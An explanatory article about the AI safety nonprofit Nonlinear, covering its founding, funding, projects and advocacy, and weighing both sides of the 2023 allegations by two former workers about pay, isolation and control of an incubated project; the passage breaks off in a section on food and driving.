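# Nonlinear: the AI safety incubator and the 2023 dispute over its treatment of employees

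## What is Nonlinear, and how was it meant to reduce the risk from AI?

Nonlinear is a small American nonprofit that looks for ways to make a catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence less likely and tries to turn the best ones into working projects. Kat Woods and Emerson Spartz announced it in March 2021 as the Nonlinear Fund. Its projects include a text-to-speech podcast of online essays and a network that connects AI safety projects with funders. Many people know Nonlinear mainly for a dispute over how it treated two former workers. Ben Pace, who worked at the organisation that runs the discussion site LessWrong, published their allegations on 7 September 2023, and Nonlinear contested them in a long reply that December.

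Nonlinear grew out of effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good and then act on the answers. The movement supplied much of the early money for AI safety. Some members give priority to existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential, and they tend to rank advanced AI among the largest sources of that risk. The dispute took place on the EA Forum, where effective altruists argue, recruit and raise money, and on LessWrong, a site for the overlapping rationalist community, which has a long-standing interest in AI and in how to reason well.

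### The founders

Before Nonlinear, Woods co-founded Charity Science Outreach, which was meant to help other charities; Charity Science Health, which worked to raise vaccination rates in India; and Charity Entrepreneurship, an incubator for new charities in global poverty and animal welfare. (An incubator picks project ideas and helps people start them with money, advice and staff.) The Foresight Institute's biography for a talk by Woods credits Charity Entrepreneurship with launching 18 charities and Charity Science Health with helping to vaccinate more than 200,000 children. It also says that GiveWell, which evaluates charities, had estimated the vaccination work to be about as cost-effective as the Against Malaria Foundation. A speaker's biography is weak evidence for these results, but Woods clearly had a method for choosing charities and some experience starting them.

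Emerson Spartz founded MuggleNet, a Harry Potter fan site, as a boy. He later founded Dose, a digital media company that specialised in shareable content and had $35 million in funding. He brought Nonlinear his experience of reaching large audiences and, in time, a good deal of his own money. He helped to run it part-time while also investing in start-ups. Woods was its public voice and wrote most of its early posts. Emerson's brother, Drew Spartz, became the third core member.

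Woods's EA Forum account is now under the name Kat Spartz. She still appeared as Kat Woods in July 2024, in Spencer Greenberg's interview with her in Clearer Thinking's *Concrete actions anyone can take to help improve AI safety* (2024), and nearly everything about Nonlinear uses that name.

### The plan of March 2021

Woods set out the plan on the EA Forum on 18 March 2021 in *Introducing The Nonlinear Fund* (Spartz, 2021), which now appears under her newer surname. A team of analysts would find promising ways to reduce the risk from AI, and Nonlinear would then make the best ones happen. The method came from Charity Entrepreneurship and centred on a spreadsheet.

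Analysts first list as many ideas as they can in a spreadsheet, one per row. They choose the criteria that matter most, such as cost-effectiveness or likely knock-on effects, and give each a column. They then research how well each idea does on each criterion. Next, they try to rule ideas out by looking for evidence against them or for a single consideration that would disqualify an idea regardless of its other scores. Finally, they compare the remaining ideas and plan how to carry them out.

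For example, Woods suggested in the comments finding personal assistants for leading AI safety researchers. The analysts would estimate what an assistant costs and how many hours of research that frees, then look for reasons the idea might fail. If the researchers can already hire assistants easily, for instance, a new service would add little, and the analysts should drop the idea even if its other numbers look good.

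The procedure has some value because it guards against falling for the first attractive idea, but it cannot supply the numbers in the cells. Nobody can count averted catastrophes the way a vaccination charity can count vaccinated children, with a total that an outside evaluator can check. Brian Tan, a commenter on the post, suggested that technical safety research might take two years or more to show whether it had worked. That estimate covers only the wait for a research result, not for any effect on the risk itself.

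Woods listed four ways to act on the ideas that survived: grants, advocacy, requests for proposals (RFPs), and incubating the idea in-house. She expected to rely mostly on grants and RFPs. An RFP is a public offer to fund whoever can best carry out an idea that the funder has already chosen. The announcement makes the case for RFPs with a story about a programme officer at a large foundation who has a good idea for making AI safer and plenty of money to spend on it. She finds no organisation already doing the work, or only one team that she doubts is up to the job. She could start the project herself, but her present post is too valuable to leave. Ordinary grantmaking cannot help her because it chooses among projects that already exist.

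A funder can use an RFP to advertise a project idea. In Woods's example, Nonlinear names the project and offers up to $200,000 to the right team or teams. Organisations that never knew a funder was interested can now apply, and so can individuals who like the idea. The notice also spreads the idea by showing people that there is money behind it. Applicants send a plan, a case for their own competence and a budget. The funder interviews the strongest, picks one, and then checks in perhaps once a month or once a year. This takes far less management than running the project in-house.

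The $200,000 was an illustration, not a sum set aside. Woods gave no timetable for RFPs or grant rounds. When a commenter asked where the money would come from, she replied that Nonlinear would raise funds for specific ideas once it had found them, and would also seek general donations from people who trusted its research. An RFP can turn up a team nobody knew about, but the funder still has to tell a good team from a bad one, in a field where good work is hard to recognise.

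### The objection about expertise

This was more or less the first thing readers noticed. Tan pointed out that neither founder seemed to have a background in technical AI safety research, and asked why Nonlinear would be able to research and rank interventions without one. Tan also asked whether it would do better with a co-founder or full-time researcher who had that training. The comment received 85 points on the Forum, compared with 71 for the post.

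Woods replied that there had been a misunderstanding, and that Nonlinear did not intend to do technical safety work and would focus on non-technical projects for the time being. She was studying machine learning mainly so that she could talk to people who knew it better. When Tan asked what a non-technical intervention might be, Woods gave the assistants as an example. She argued that if a shortage of talent was holding the field back, recruiting more people would help, and so would making the existing people more productive. Tan liked the idea.

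The reply deals with only half of the objection. Recruiting an assistant requires no understanding of neural networks, but deciding whose time is worth buying depends on a view about which research is promising, and that is the technical judgement Tan had asked about. Woods gave a better answer elsewhere in the thread, after another commenter suggested that Nonlinear let established AI safety organisations advise on what was worth doing and then carry it out. Woods said this was already part of the plan, and that one of the first steps would be to ask those organisations which projects they wanted done. She was also assembling a board of machine-learning experts, and was delaying permanent hires until outsiders had commented on the strategy.

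A commenter writing as MichaelA worried instead that a newcomer that looked naive or slapdash could damage the reputations and relationships of everyone else working on AI safety. Woods answered that she lost sleep over the possibility of doing harm, and said she had dropped a project the year before because experts were uneasy about it, even though their reasons had not convinced her. Nonlinear had also named a panel of advisers to look for dangers in its plans before it acted on them: Jonas Vollmer, Spencer Greenberg, Alex Zhu, Robert Miles and David Moss. Greenberg is the podcast host who later interviewed Woods, and Miles makes videos about AI safety. Woods did not describe the panel as having any say over how Nonlinear ran itself or treated its staff.

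One further question went unanswered in the thread: what could Nonlinear do that the existing funders of AI safety could not?

### From fund to incubator

Nonlinear moved away from being a funder. In January 2022 Woods advertised for people to start a hiring agency for the EA movement, with Nonlinear's backing. Nonlinear's researchers had concluded that hiring personal assistants was one of the best uses for such an agency. As with the request for proposals in its original plan, Nonlinear chose the idea first and then looked for a team, but this time it meant to stay involved as the incubator.

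The organisation also dropped "Fund" from its name. When a Forum user asked what had become of the AI safety fund, a team member replied that Nonlinear wanted to launch its own projects as well as fund other people's, and that it had gone back and forth between focusing on AI safety and on existential risk more broadly. The user had reason to ask, since the projects listed on Nonlinear's website looked to be mostly general support for the EA movement. In his Forum profile, Emerson Spartz calls Nonlinear "an x-risk incubator", where "x-risk" is short for existential risk.

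### Money

At the launch, Woods said that a single donor, whom she did not name, was paying for everything. Nonlinear later said that Emerson Spartz gave a six-figure sum every year, which makes him an obvious candidate, though nothing confirms that he was the donor.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2022) lists Nonlinear's largest known grant, $599,000 for general support from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, in the first half of 2022. Only two grants on that round's published list were larger. Five advisers had scored the applications by how much good they expected each extra dollar to do. The fund warns that its process favours projects that at least one adviser is excited about, so the grant shows that Nonlinear had a keen supporter among the advisers, but the five may not have agreed.

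A further $250,000 came from the Future Fund, a charitable fund financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The EA Forum's reference entry on Nonlinear gives this figure, and the entry's edit history, EA Forum (2021), traces it to the Future Fund's list of grants. After FTX collapsed in November 2022, Nonlinear offered small emergency grants to people whom the Future Fund could no longer pay, using money that had not come from FTX.

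Open Philanthropy, for years the largest funder in the movement, recommended just $15,000, to incubate the agency for personal assistants. The EA Infrastructure Fund gave $73,000 to a hiring agency that Nonlinear was incubating. That money went directly to the hiring agency, and the fund required a contract stating which responsibilities and decisions belonged to the agency's founders and which to Nonlinear.

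### Legal form and board

Nonlinear had no charity of its own for much of this time. The founders had first planned to use Spartz Philanthropies, a dormant body that Emerson Spartz had set up in 2018, but the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) revoked its tax-exempt status in 2021 after it went three years without filing the required returns. Nonlinear says that it had filed for an extension, that the IRS overlooked this, and that an appeal was taking too long. In the meantime Rethink Charity, which had a separate board, acted as Nonlinear's fiscal sponsor. It accepted grants on Nonlinear's behalf, paid them out according to an agreed budget and read progress reports. This is why Tallinn's grant lists Rethink Charity as the recipient.

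The current company, Nonlinear Inc., dates from 2022 and is based in Indiana. Granted AI's *Nonlinear Inc* dates the company's tax-exempt ruling to 2023. Siviq, a site that republishes American charities' tax returns, lists Emerson Spartz, Andrew Spartz (presumably Drew) and their father, Thomas, as the three directors in both the first return, for 2022, and the 2024 return. Nonlinear reported that none of them counted as independent. Woods is not listed as a director or officer in either year. The company's conflict-of-interest policy requires anyone with a conflict to leave the room before the vote, so a conflict involving the family could leave no directors to vote.

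| Year | Contributions | Spending | Grants within spending | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $644,315 | $60,072 | $53,685 | $551,247 |
| 2023 | $717,872 | $373,980 | $301,578 | $908,913 |
| 2024 | $35,010 | $217,375 | $47,139 | $756,116 |

These figures cover only the new company. They leave out 2021, and probably much of what Nonlinear spent through Rethink Charity in 2022, so they are a poor guide to its budget in the period the former workers described.

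The mission statement on Nonlinear's returns refers to "critical global challenges" and does not mention AI. According to Grantable's *Nonlinear Inc*, the IRS received all three returns on 13 May 2025, so the wording may reflect how Nonlinear saw itself by then rather than in 2022. In its 2024 return, still the latest on file in September 2026, Nonlinear reported that it had shifted during the year away from direct support for technical research and towards public awareness and education. It said it was now paying mainly for its own projects and had less need to raise outside money. Contributions fell by 95% in 2024, the first full year after Pace's post. The public returns withhold donors' names, so they do not show whether the dispute drove any donors away.

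## What has Nonlinear built, before and since 2023?

Nonlinear built most of its early projects for people who already worried about AI, to get their work read or to get them money. Later it turned to the general public. It also incubated projects with other people, and control of one of those projects became part of the dispute.

### The Nonlinear Library

Nonlinear launched the Library in October 2021, using text-to-speech software to turn forum posts into podcast episodes that people could listen to while they commuted or did chores. Much of the argument about AI safety takes place in long posts on the EA Forum, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, a smaller site for technical research on making AI systems do what people intend. Few people read more than a fraction of these posts.

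At launch, an EA Forum post needed 25 upvotes to be made into an episode and a LessWrong post needed 30, while every Alignment Forum post qualified because there were so few. Nonlinear estimated that an episode cost about $1, compared with at least $30 to hire someone to read the post aloud, and guessed that human readers would manage at most seven articles a week. It later added a separate feed for each forum and playlists of roughly the 400 most upvoted posts on each.

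The launch post argues for the project with invented numbers. A researcher spends 100 hours on a report, and each relevant reader who finishes it goes on to do $1,000 worth of good. If 500 people open the report and a fifth of them finish it, the researcher has produced $100,000 of value, or $1,000 an hour. If another 100 people listen to it on the way to work, the value doubles at almost no cost. Because the Library would do this for nearly everything the community wrote, raising the EA Forum's readership by 1% could matter more than raising one researcher's by 50%.

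The arithmetic is correct, but it matters only if listeners would not have read the report anyway and then do something because of it, and nobody measured either. Some commenters were enthusiastic. One said three months after the launch that The Nonlinear Library had replaced most of their "more vapid listening" and got them through an extra 10 to 20 hours of material a week. Another had listened to six posts at five in the morning while walking a baby to sleep. A LessWrong author asked Nonlinear to publish listening statistics so that writers could see which posts people listened to. A podcast directory lists 2,558 episodes in the Library's EA Forum feed alone, but that figure shows only how many posts were converted to audio.

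Nonlinear did not ask authors for permission first. Woods argued that asking everyone would make the project unworkable, that more than 99.9% of authors would be thrilled, and that the rest could fill in a form to opt out. A commenter replied that copyright does not work that way. An author who had already objected pointed out that the EA Forum did not have 10,000 authors, so a single objection disproved Woods's estimate that fewer than 0.01% would mind. One defender of the Library argued that only the authors could sue, so keeping them happy would settle the matter. Another could easily imagine browser extensions soon reading this well to anyone, and saw the Library as early access to that technology. The opt-out probably suited most authors, but the few who cared where their writing appeared had to act to have it removed.

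The forums eventually began narrating posts themselves. In *Announcing: EA Forum Podcast*, the Forum's own team hoped to work with Nonlinear on better narration, including better handling of the graphs and formulae that matter in technical posts. In May 2023 the Forum began a pilot that gave every new post an AI narration, though only posts with more than 125 karma (the site's points) went out on its podcast feed (peterhartree, Walker and colleagues, 2023, *Announcement*). Nonlinear stopped publishing new episodes of The Nonlinear Library on 26 September 2024. In the closing notice, it told subscribers that the Library had published thousands of episodes and that new ones would no longer have "any counterfactual impact", meaning that listeners would get the same thing without it. This was a good reason to close, and few organisations close a popular project for it. It also implies that the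 Library's main contribution was to bring audio to these forums one to three years earlier than they would otherwise have had it.

### Superlinear and the Support Fund

Superlinear was a website where Nonlinear posted prizes for work on existential risk. With a prize, as with the requests for proposals in the original plan, the funder names the task, but it pays only after seeing the work. The funder doesn't have to pick the right team in advance, but entrants risk wasting their effort.

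One Superlinear prize removed most of that risk by paying $500 for every blog post that engaged with a set question in good faith. Entrants had to write at least about 1,000 words, point to their evidence and mention any reasons to doubt it. There was no deadline, each person could win once, and Superlinear kept the right to change the amount. Terms like these should attract people who would never enter a contest, but they give writers little reason to do more than meet the requirements. In 2022 Drew Spartz announced the $100,000 Truman Prize for work that people in effective altruism had done anonymously.

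In *I'll pay you a $1,000 bounty for coming up with a good bounty*, Emerson Spartz also offered $1,000 for any idea for an existential-risk bounty that went on to win funding. He would show the promising ideas to people with relevant expertise. He suggested that a panel of AI safety experts could judge bounty entries, since contestants tend to satisfy the letter of a fixed measure and miss its purpose. He also proposed that effective altruists pay for mistakes found in papers and blog posts, citing the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who paid $2.56 for each error that readers found in his books. That seems the most promising of these ideas, because mistakes are fairly easy to verify, while good new thinking about existential risk is not, so a prize for it depends heavily on its judges.

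The Nonlinear Support Fund paid for things that might help people in AI safety work better, such as coaching, therapy, classes and books. It would also pay for a consultant who advised the applicant but did not do the applicant's work. Applicants qualified only if their employer did not already cover the service. Woods told one LessWrong reader that anyone who worked full-time on improving the long-term future and earned less than $100,000 a year would most likely qualify, though Nonlinear waived any income limit for most services. It paid eligible applicants in the order they applied.

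The reasoning is the same as in Woods's case for personal assistants. Paying in order of application also avoids the objection about expertise, since nobody at Nonlinear has to decide whose research matters most. The drawback is that coaching for someone on a hopeless project gets the same priority as coaching for someone on a good one. By March 2024, according to *Funding opportunity for personal/professional development*, people were applying for this kind of help through the Nonlinear Network instead, with a deadline of 29 March.

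### Emergency money after FTX

When FTX collapsed in November 2022, some Future Fund grantees did not receive money they had been counting on, in some cases for their salaries. Those who had already received money worried about whether it was right, or even legal, to spend it. Nonlinear was also a Future Fund grantee and had not decided that question for itself.

On 13 November, Nonlinear offered grantees bridge funding of less than $10,000 each. The application took under ten minutes, and Nonlinear promised to reply as soon as it could. It modelled the offer on Fast Grants, a programme that had given scientists quick money for Covid research. The funds came from the team's own money and from people who earn to give, which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the income.

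Nonlinear had a small budget, so it asked other donors to help, and the blogger Scott Alexander put it in touch with a few dozen. With applicants' permission, Nonlinear put their applications in a shared database that about 30 donors could browse. It also set up a group chat where donors could share what they learned about applicants. Some donors, including Alexander, saw Nonlinear's recommendations and let it decide which applications to fund, while others decided for themselves. Together they gave away about $500,000. If every grant was under the advertised limit, more than fifty people received one.

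Nonlinear estimated that sharing the applications had led to perhaps ten times as much money and four times as many recipients as it would have managed alone. On that estimate, Nonlinear would have given about $50,000 by itself. The estimate is rough and comes from the organisation that ran the scheme, but it is plausible that sharing helped, because donors had no other list of stranded grantees. Nonlinear later closed the offer and sent people to larger funders. Open Philanthropy had invited applications from affected grantees in its own areas, but it did not guarantee funding and meant to apply its usual standards. A few thousand dollars could keep a grantee working while they waited for a decision.

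This is the best evidence that any of Nonlinear's projects worked, because people had a definite problem and about half a million dollars reached them quickly. But it only shows that the money arrived. Whether the work it kept going made AI any safer depends on how good the Future Fund's original choices were.

### The Nonlinear Network

Nonlinear got the idea for a permanent version from the emergency scheme, and announced it on 12 April 2023. It had spoken to dozens of people who were earning to give, many of whom said they wanted to fund AI safety but did not know where to find projects. Many potential applicants knew of only one or two funders, sometimes just the Long-Term Future Fund, an EA grantmaker, and gave up before starting because raising money seemed too hard.

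Nonlinear runs a funding round that lets applicants reach many donors with one application. A researcher seeking money for a year's work on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside an AI model, can reuse an application she has already sent to another funder. She can ask for anything from a few thousand dollars to a few million. Nonlinear moved the deadline from 17 to 24 May because the original date clashed with a deadline for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Donors apply separately to join the round and describe their interests, and soon after the deadline Nonlinear gives them access to a database of suitable applications. A donor who likes the researcher's project can write to her directly or have Nonlinear coordinate, and then decides independently whether to fund it. Donors who aren't interested don't have to send her a rejection.

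The Network had about 50 funders by the time the round was under way, up from about 30 at the announcement. It connected projects with donors but did not promise to match their donations. *Nonlinear Network Information Session*, the Foresight Institute's summary of a talk by Woods, mentions plans for later rounds with matched donations and with quadratic funding, a way of dividing a matching pool that favours projects with many supporters. In its standard form, a project's target is the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. A hundred people giving $1 each produce a target of $10,000, while one person giving $100 produces a target of $100. The pool covers as much of the gap between the donations and the target as it can. The summary credits the Network to the Foresight Institute, but Nonlinear created and ran it.

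A reader of the announcement asked what would stop donors from funding harmful projects. The Long-Term Future Fund might notice that a project was dangerous, but one of 50 private donors might miss the danger. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. When many people can each act alone, the most optimistic of them decides for everyone. If each of 50 donors independently had a 2% chance of mistaking a harmful project for a good one, the chance that at least one would fund it would be about 64%.

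Nonlinear replied that the donors were giving anyway, that the Long-Term Future Fund makes mistakes too, and that people on the Forum would harshly criticize a bad idea. It was more worried about a "bureaucrat's curse", in which people with good projects hear one refusal and give up. The reply about Forum critics is weak, since a donor can pay for a project before anyone there has heard of it. But the same arithmetic supports the worry about refusals. A good project that each donor has only a 2% chance of appreciating also has about a 64% chance of finding one who does. So the Network helps if the large funders are turning away more good projects than dangerous ones, which depends on the applicants rather than the Network's design.

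Another commenter had often heard from large funders that everything in AI safety that should get money already got it. Nonlinear answered that judging these projects is harder than judging start-ups, and that even Y Combinator, the best-known start-up incubator, is wrong about most of its bets. Large funders often have one person read an application, and that person may be tired or know little about the subject. They also have little time for small grants. This is persuasive, but in the same post Nonlinear encouraged people to apply by pointing out that several EA funders accepted more than half of applications. At those rates, most neglected projects would have to be ones whose founders never applied, or ones that somebody had read and rejected.

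A third reader worried that each donor would hold back, assuming that one of the other 49 would pay. The emergency scheme suggests that this doesn't always happen. But its donors knew that the applicants were in trouble and had already passed a review by the Future Fund, and neither is true of a new project.

The Foresight Institute calls the first round successful but doesn't say how many applications or grants there were, or how much money was given. The total can't be found in Nonlinear's tax returns, because they don't include money that donors pay directly to applicants. Woods later described the Network as a place where donors could browse AI safety projects that still needed money, read what experts thought of them, and sort them by votes or type of work. The expert opinions partly address the worry about harmful projects, as long as donors read them.

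### Public advocacy since 2023

After 2023 Nonlinear did less for researchers and more to persuade the public, a change it reported in its 2024 tax return. At its 2024 rate of spending, its reserves at the end of that year would last about three and a half years without new donations.

Woods became the most visible figure in this work. The Foresight Institute lists "buying time for alignment research" among the main themes of her Network talk. That is also the usual argument for slowing AI down, since each year of delay gives researchers another year to learn how to make very capable systems safe. Her July 2024 interview on Clearer Thinking was largely about slowing AI development, including whether it was possible, what had happened when people slowed other technologies, and which regulations might be feasible. In June 2025 she spoke in London at PauseCon, the first conference of PauseAI,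 a group that campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI systems. PauseAI UK reports that the event brought together about 60 volunteers for training as organisers and communicators.

Little of this campaign took place on LessWrong. KatWoods's list of posts there has nothing between Nonlinear's reply to its accusers in December 2023 and a short notice in December 2024 about safety testing of an OpenAI model. She posted seven times between June and September 2025, mostly about diet, alcohol and how to do good. An essay arguing that people who hate factory farming should still eat meat got 301 points, while a post on whether to start a for-profit AI safety organisation got 8.

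Her larger audience was on social media, where she posted memes about AI risk to several sections of Reddit. A LessWrong user called just_browsing was annoyed enough by them to write a post titled "Everywhere I Look, I See Kat Woods". The critic agreed with her that AI safety was pressing, and usually agreed with the facts behind the memes, but did not find them funny. The more serious complaint was that one meme seemed to treat every objection to AI risk as easy to debunk, so that only a stupid person could still have doubts, even though thoughtful people have worked on these questions for years and remain very uncertain. The critic also feared a backlash like the one against the animal rights group PETA, whose stunts may have put some people off vegetarianism.

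Another commenter replied that LessWrong's standards of argument do not apply to the rest of the world, where trying to persuade people is normal, and that many of the memes answered bad arguments that people really make. Woods has argued more generally that people in AI safety spend too much effort avoiding anything that might look bad, because they get respect and funding for worrying about what could go wrong.

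The critic is right about the meme, because a joke that makes doubters look stupid misrepresents a question on which well-informed people disagree. Whether the memes help or do harm is a separate question. Many of them got plenty of upvotes, but just_browsing pointed out that people who dislike such memes leave the forums where they appear, so the votes come from those who stay.

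## What did the former employees allege, and how did Nonlinear answer?

The two sides agree on the outline of events. In 2021 and 2022 two workers, whom Pace called Alice and Chloe, travelled and lived with Woods and the Spartz brothers, moving to a new holiday rental once or twice a month. The founders covered their housing, food and travel, and for part of the time also gave each $1,000 a month. Chloe had answered a job advertisement and worked partly on operations and partly as a personal assistant. Alice joined in November 2021 as a guest with a remote job elsewhere, and began working with Nonlinear around February 2022. Both had left by the end of July 2022.

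Pace (2023), in *Sharing Information About Nonlinear*, concluded that both had "quite horrendous experiences". He held Woods and Emerson Spartz significantly responsible for the harm and for the workers' silence afterwards. He warned readers that he had mostly searched for negative information, and he put probabilities on four claims:

| Claim | Pace's probability |
|---|---|
| Emerson Spartz uses more vicious and adversarial tactics in conflicts than 99% of people active in EA, existential risk and AI safety | 95% |
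| Alice and Chloe depended on their bosses (financially, socially and legally, taken together) more than employees do at any other organisation Pace knew of in those fields, some FTX staff excepted | 85% |
| Both took physical and legal risks they strongly regretted, suffered emotionally, came away financially worse off, gained almost no professional advancement and needed several months to recover | 90% |
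| Both had credible reason to be very scared of retaliation for sharing negative information, far more than at any other organisation in those fields | 85% |

Pace's 90% covers five different harms. If they were independent, he would have to be about 98% sure of each. A bad job tends to produce several of them together, so he could be less sure of each than that, but he would still have to be very confident.

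The claim about Spartz's tactics rests largely on stories he told employees and visitors about his business career. In one, a teenage business partner sued to get out of a deal, and Spartz got him to negotiate again by working with well-known YouTubers on videos attacking him. Spartz told Pace that the partner was using a legal technicality to take his whole company, and that the settlement paid the partner $10,000 a month for seven years. Pace had not confirmed the contract or heard the partner's side. Someone else reported that Spartz had talked about hiring someone to stalk an opponent. Spartz denied this and thought he had probably been describing what other people might do. He said he told such stories to toughen up naive effective altruists. These stories are better evidence that his employees had reason to be afraid than that he would have acted that way.

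Nonlinear replied in *Nonlinear's Evidence* (2023) with screenshots, financial records and interview recordings. The blogger Ozy Brennan, who read the full reply and its appendix, found that Pace had made several errors. Brennan also found that Woods, the main author of the reply, often put paraphrases in quotation marks and worded them more strongly than anything Pace or Chloe had written. Some of the rebuttals therefore address claims nobody had published.

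Pace had paraphrased Nonlinear's side earlier, after a three-hour call with the founders. He sent the paraphrase to Spartz, who replied "Good summary!" Nonlinear objects that Pace left out the rest of the response, in which Spartz said that some points needed clarification and that the draft contained dozens of false claims. The paraphrase is still useful because it differs from Nonlinear's December reply on two of the most disputed points.

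### Pay and duties

Pace reported a verbal agreement that Chloe's pay would come to about $75,000 a year. She received $1,000 a month in cash, and the rest was supposed to come as rent, groceries and travel. Chloe did not believe these made up the difference, and Pace believed nobody had done the accounts to check.

Nonlinear estimated the package at around $70,000, about $58,000 of it in kind, but said it had never planned to reach a set total. By its account, Chloe would live as the founders lived, at their expense, and keep the stipend. Nonlinear said it had a written work contract and interview recordings proving she knew this. It summarized her complaint as a claim that it had refused to write the agreement down. Pace had said only that the two sides agreed the salary verbally, though a reader of his post could easily have assumed there was no contract. Brennan concluded that both workers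 had agreed to the system and were not surprised by it.

Nonlinear's figure for the package is roughly right as a measure of what it spent, but too high as a measure of what the workers earned. Brennan went through Nonlinear's accounts and found that it was on course to spend $70,000 to $75,000 a year on each worker, although the columns did not add up. About a quarter of the spending on Chloe, or $17,500 at $70,000 a year, went on flights, a car, a laptop and a phone that she needed for the job. Many employers would treat these as business costs, although Chloe kept the laptop. Another third was rent. Some of the money listed for Alice paid for rooms while she was staying elsewhere. The workers also could not save the value of a plane ticket or use it to pay rent somewhere else.

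Nonlinear thinks Chloe could save her entire stipend. If so, she was "financially worse off", as Pace put it, only compared with earning an ordinary salary. The two sides also disagree about her resignation. Woods told Pace that Chloe had asked for $75,000 on top of her expenses. Chloe said she had wanted the money instead of having her expenses covered, so that she could choose her own housing, meals and travel.

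Alice's pay is harder to reconstruct. By her account, she received no salary for five months, then about $1,000 a month for two months, and about $6,000 after she quit. Nonlinear dated the first payment to February rather than April. It also says that when she asked for cash three months into the job, it let her choose her own pay, and she chose $72,000 a year, or $6,000 a month, which is about what she received after quitting. Both accounts could be right if Alice chose the higher salary and left after about a month on it.

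The founders disagreed about whether Alice was an employee. Pace understood that Woods had considered herself Alice's manager since late February, while Spartz thought Alice was travelling and collaborating with them by choice and regarded the $1,000 a month as a gift.

Pace also wrote that the nonprofit never legally employed either worker. Nonlinear answered that start-ups often begin work before they incorporate, and that setting up the company was one of Chloe's first tasks. Brennan replied that Spartz Philanthropies and Nonlinear's fiscal sponsor, Rethink Charity, already existed and could have employed them. Brennan, who is not a lawyer, also thought the pay structure probably broke tax and minimum-wage laws. No court seems to have considered the question.

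The workers told Pace that they did all the menial tasks in the house and found this demeaning. Pace did not say that chores were part of Chloe's job. The advertisement had not mentioned cleaning, but Brennan says the interview transcripts show that Chloe agreed to it before she started. Nonlinear says that assistant work took up about 10% of Chloe's time, by her own time records, and that she had two paid hours a day for professional development. Brennan put the housekeeping at five to ten hours a week. None of this explains why Alice, who had not signed up as an assistant, also had to do chores.

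### Money owed to Alice

According to Pace, Alice had less than €1,000 in her bank account for much of her last two months at Nonlinear, and €700 when she quit, which was not enough for that month's bills. Nonlinear paid her about €2,900 within a week, which Pace called outstanding salary and Nonlinear called outstanding expenses. Pace added that Alice did not claim Nonlinear had failed to pay her. His point was how dependent she had become on a much wealthier employer.

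Nonlinear says Alice did tell people that it had not paid her, and it showed Pace messages from people who had come away thinking she received either nothing or $500. She had actually received about $8,000. Nonlinear says it always paid on time and that delays arose because she had not submitted her expenses or checked her account. It also says she had a second bank account and a business that, by her own account, made about $3,000 a month.

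Oliver Habryka, who leads Lightcone Infrastructure, where Pace worked, said in the comments on Nonlinear's reply that he and Pace had known about the business and thought it had probably never made much money. They agreed that the September post should have mentioned it. Another source of income, even a small one, is relevant to judging how trapped Alice was.

Nonlinear's own screenshots contradict its claim that it always paid on time. Brennan found that Alice's April stipend reached her in mid-June and her May stipend in July. A month's delay mattered to Alice, who had €700 in the bank. Nonlinear had sent the April money on time, but the transfer seems to have stalled during verification. Woods said the May stipend was late because Alice had wanted space.

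### Isolation

Pace reported that the group usually stayed in places where it knew no locals, and that the founders refused workers' requests to live in a separate rental. Alice and Chloe also said that the founders advised them not to spend time with "low value people", who included their families, partners and locals, but not the visitors Nonlinear invited.

Nonlinear answered that Alice had lived and worked apart from the founders for two of her four months, as dozens of effective altruists could confirm, and had spent one month with her family. It said Chloe had written the guest policy, which encouraged the workers to invite friends and family, and that someone close to Chloe had stayed for two of her five months while Nonlinear covered rent and groceries. Nonlinear also said it gave its advice about locals after Alice asked how to have more impact. It had suggested that she spend less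 time with "random bartenders" and more with the effective altruists Woods had introduced her to.

These facts refute Pace's sentence if it means that the workers could never stay anywhere else. Brennan called the wording misleading, but thought Pace had meant that Nonlinear would not pay for a separate rental, which Woods does not dispute. A commenter on Brennan's post pointed out that renting their own place would have used up nearly all of a worker's $1,000 stipend.

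Brennan also noticed that most of Nonlinear's evidence concerns contact with effective altruists, especially prominent ones in AI safety. The workers could have felt cut off from everyone outside the movement even though they were rarely alone, since an average of seven people lived in the house. The founders encouraged regular calls home but discouraged Alice from one family visit because it clashed with a visit by leading figures in the field. They seem to have ranked people by their value to the cause, though they did not forbid contact with anyone.

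### The disputed project

Alice told Pace that she had stayed so long because she expected the launch of her incubated project to make her financially independent. The project had $100,000 allocated to it from FTX. In Alice's last month, Woods told her that the money would stay in Nonlinear's account and that she would have to ask for it. Alice then quit and gave Nonlinear full ownership of the project at its request.

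Nonlinear says it had nothing to ask for, because the project was always its own. It says Alice was the project manager, with almost complete control over about $240,000 that Nonlinear had raised. It points to written descriptions of her role, and says it told her not to open a separate bank account and never gave her a grant agreement. It accuses her of secretly opening an account and trying to move the money, though not with malicious intent. Alice does not seem to have responded to this publicly.

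In Pace's earlier paraphrase, however, the founders describe "the org she was incubating with us" and say they had discussed giving her 95% control of it. That is much closer to Alice's version. In the December reply, Nonlinear also says that the project might have become an entirely separate organisation in about six months.

Clara Collier used *Asterisk*, the magazine she runs, to explain why the documents could support either side. Another charity sponsors the magazine. She reports to the charity's chief executive, keeps the magazine's money in its account and relies on its staff for accounting, but she has full control of the magazine and can take the funds with her when the magazine becomes independent. Brennan, who quotes her, concluded only that Alice could reasonably have believed the project was hers. Nonlinear's evidence about meetings, expenses and bank accounts does not rule that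 out. A written agreement at the start on who controlled the project and what would happen if it separated would have prevented most of this argument.

The two sides may also have been talking about different money. Pace told Brennan that FTX had given Nonlinear four grants of $100,000 for incubated charities, and that Alice had expected one of them. The $240,000 was for the project she managed. Brennan found no answer from Woods on whether Alice had reason to expect the $100,000. Pace was wrong that nobody else had gone through the incubator. Nonlinear's reply mentions six others, while Woods told Brennan there were five in total, including Alice.

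### Food, drugs and driving

According to Pace, Alice fell ill while she was vegan, nobody in the house was willing to go out for vegan food, and she barely ate for two days before giving up veganism. He included Nonlinear's denial. On the day he published, Woods posted screenshots in *A quick update from Nonlinear* (2023). She said the house had oatmeal, quinoa, nuts and other vegan food, that the founders had offered to cook it, and that they had also picked up food for Alice.

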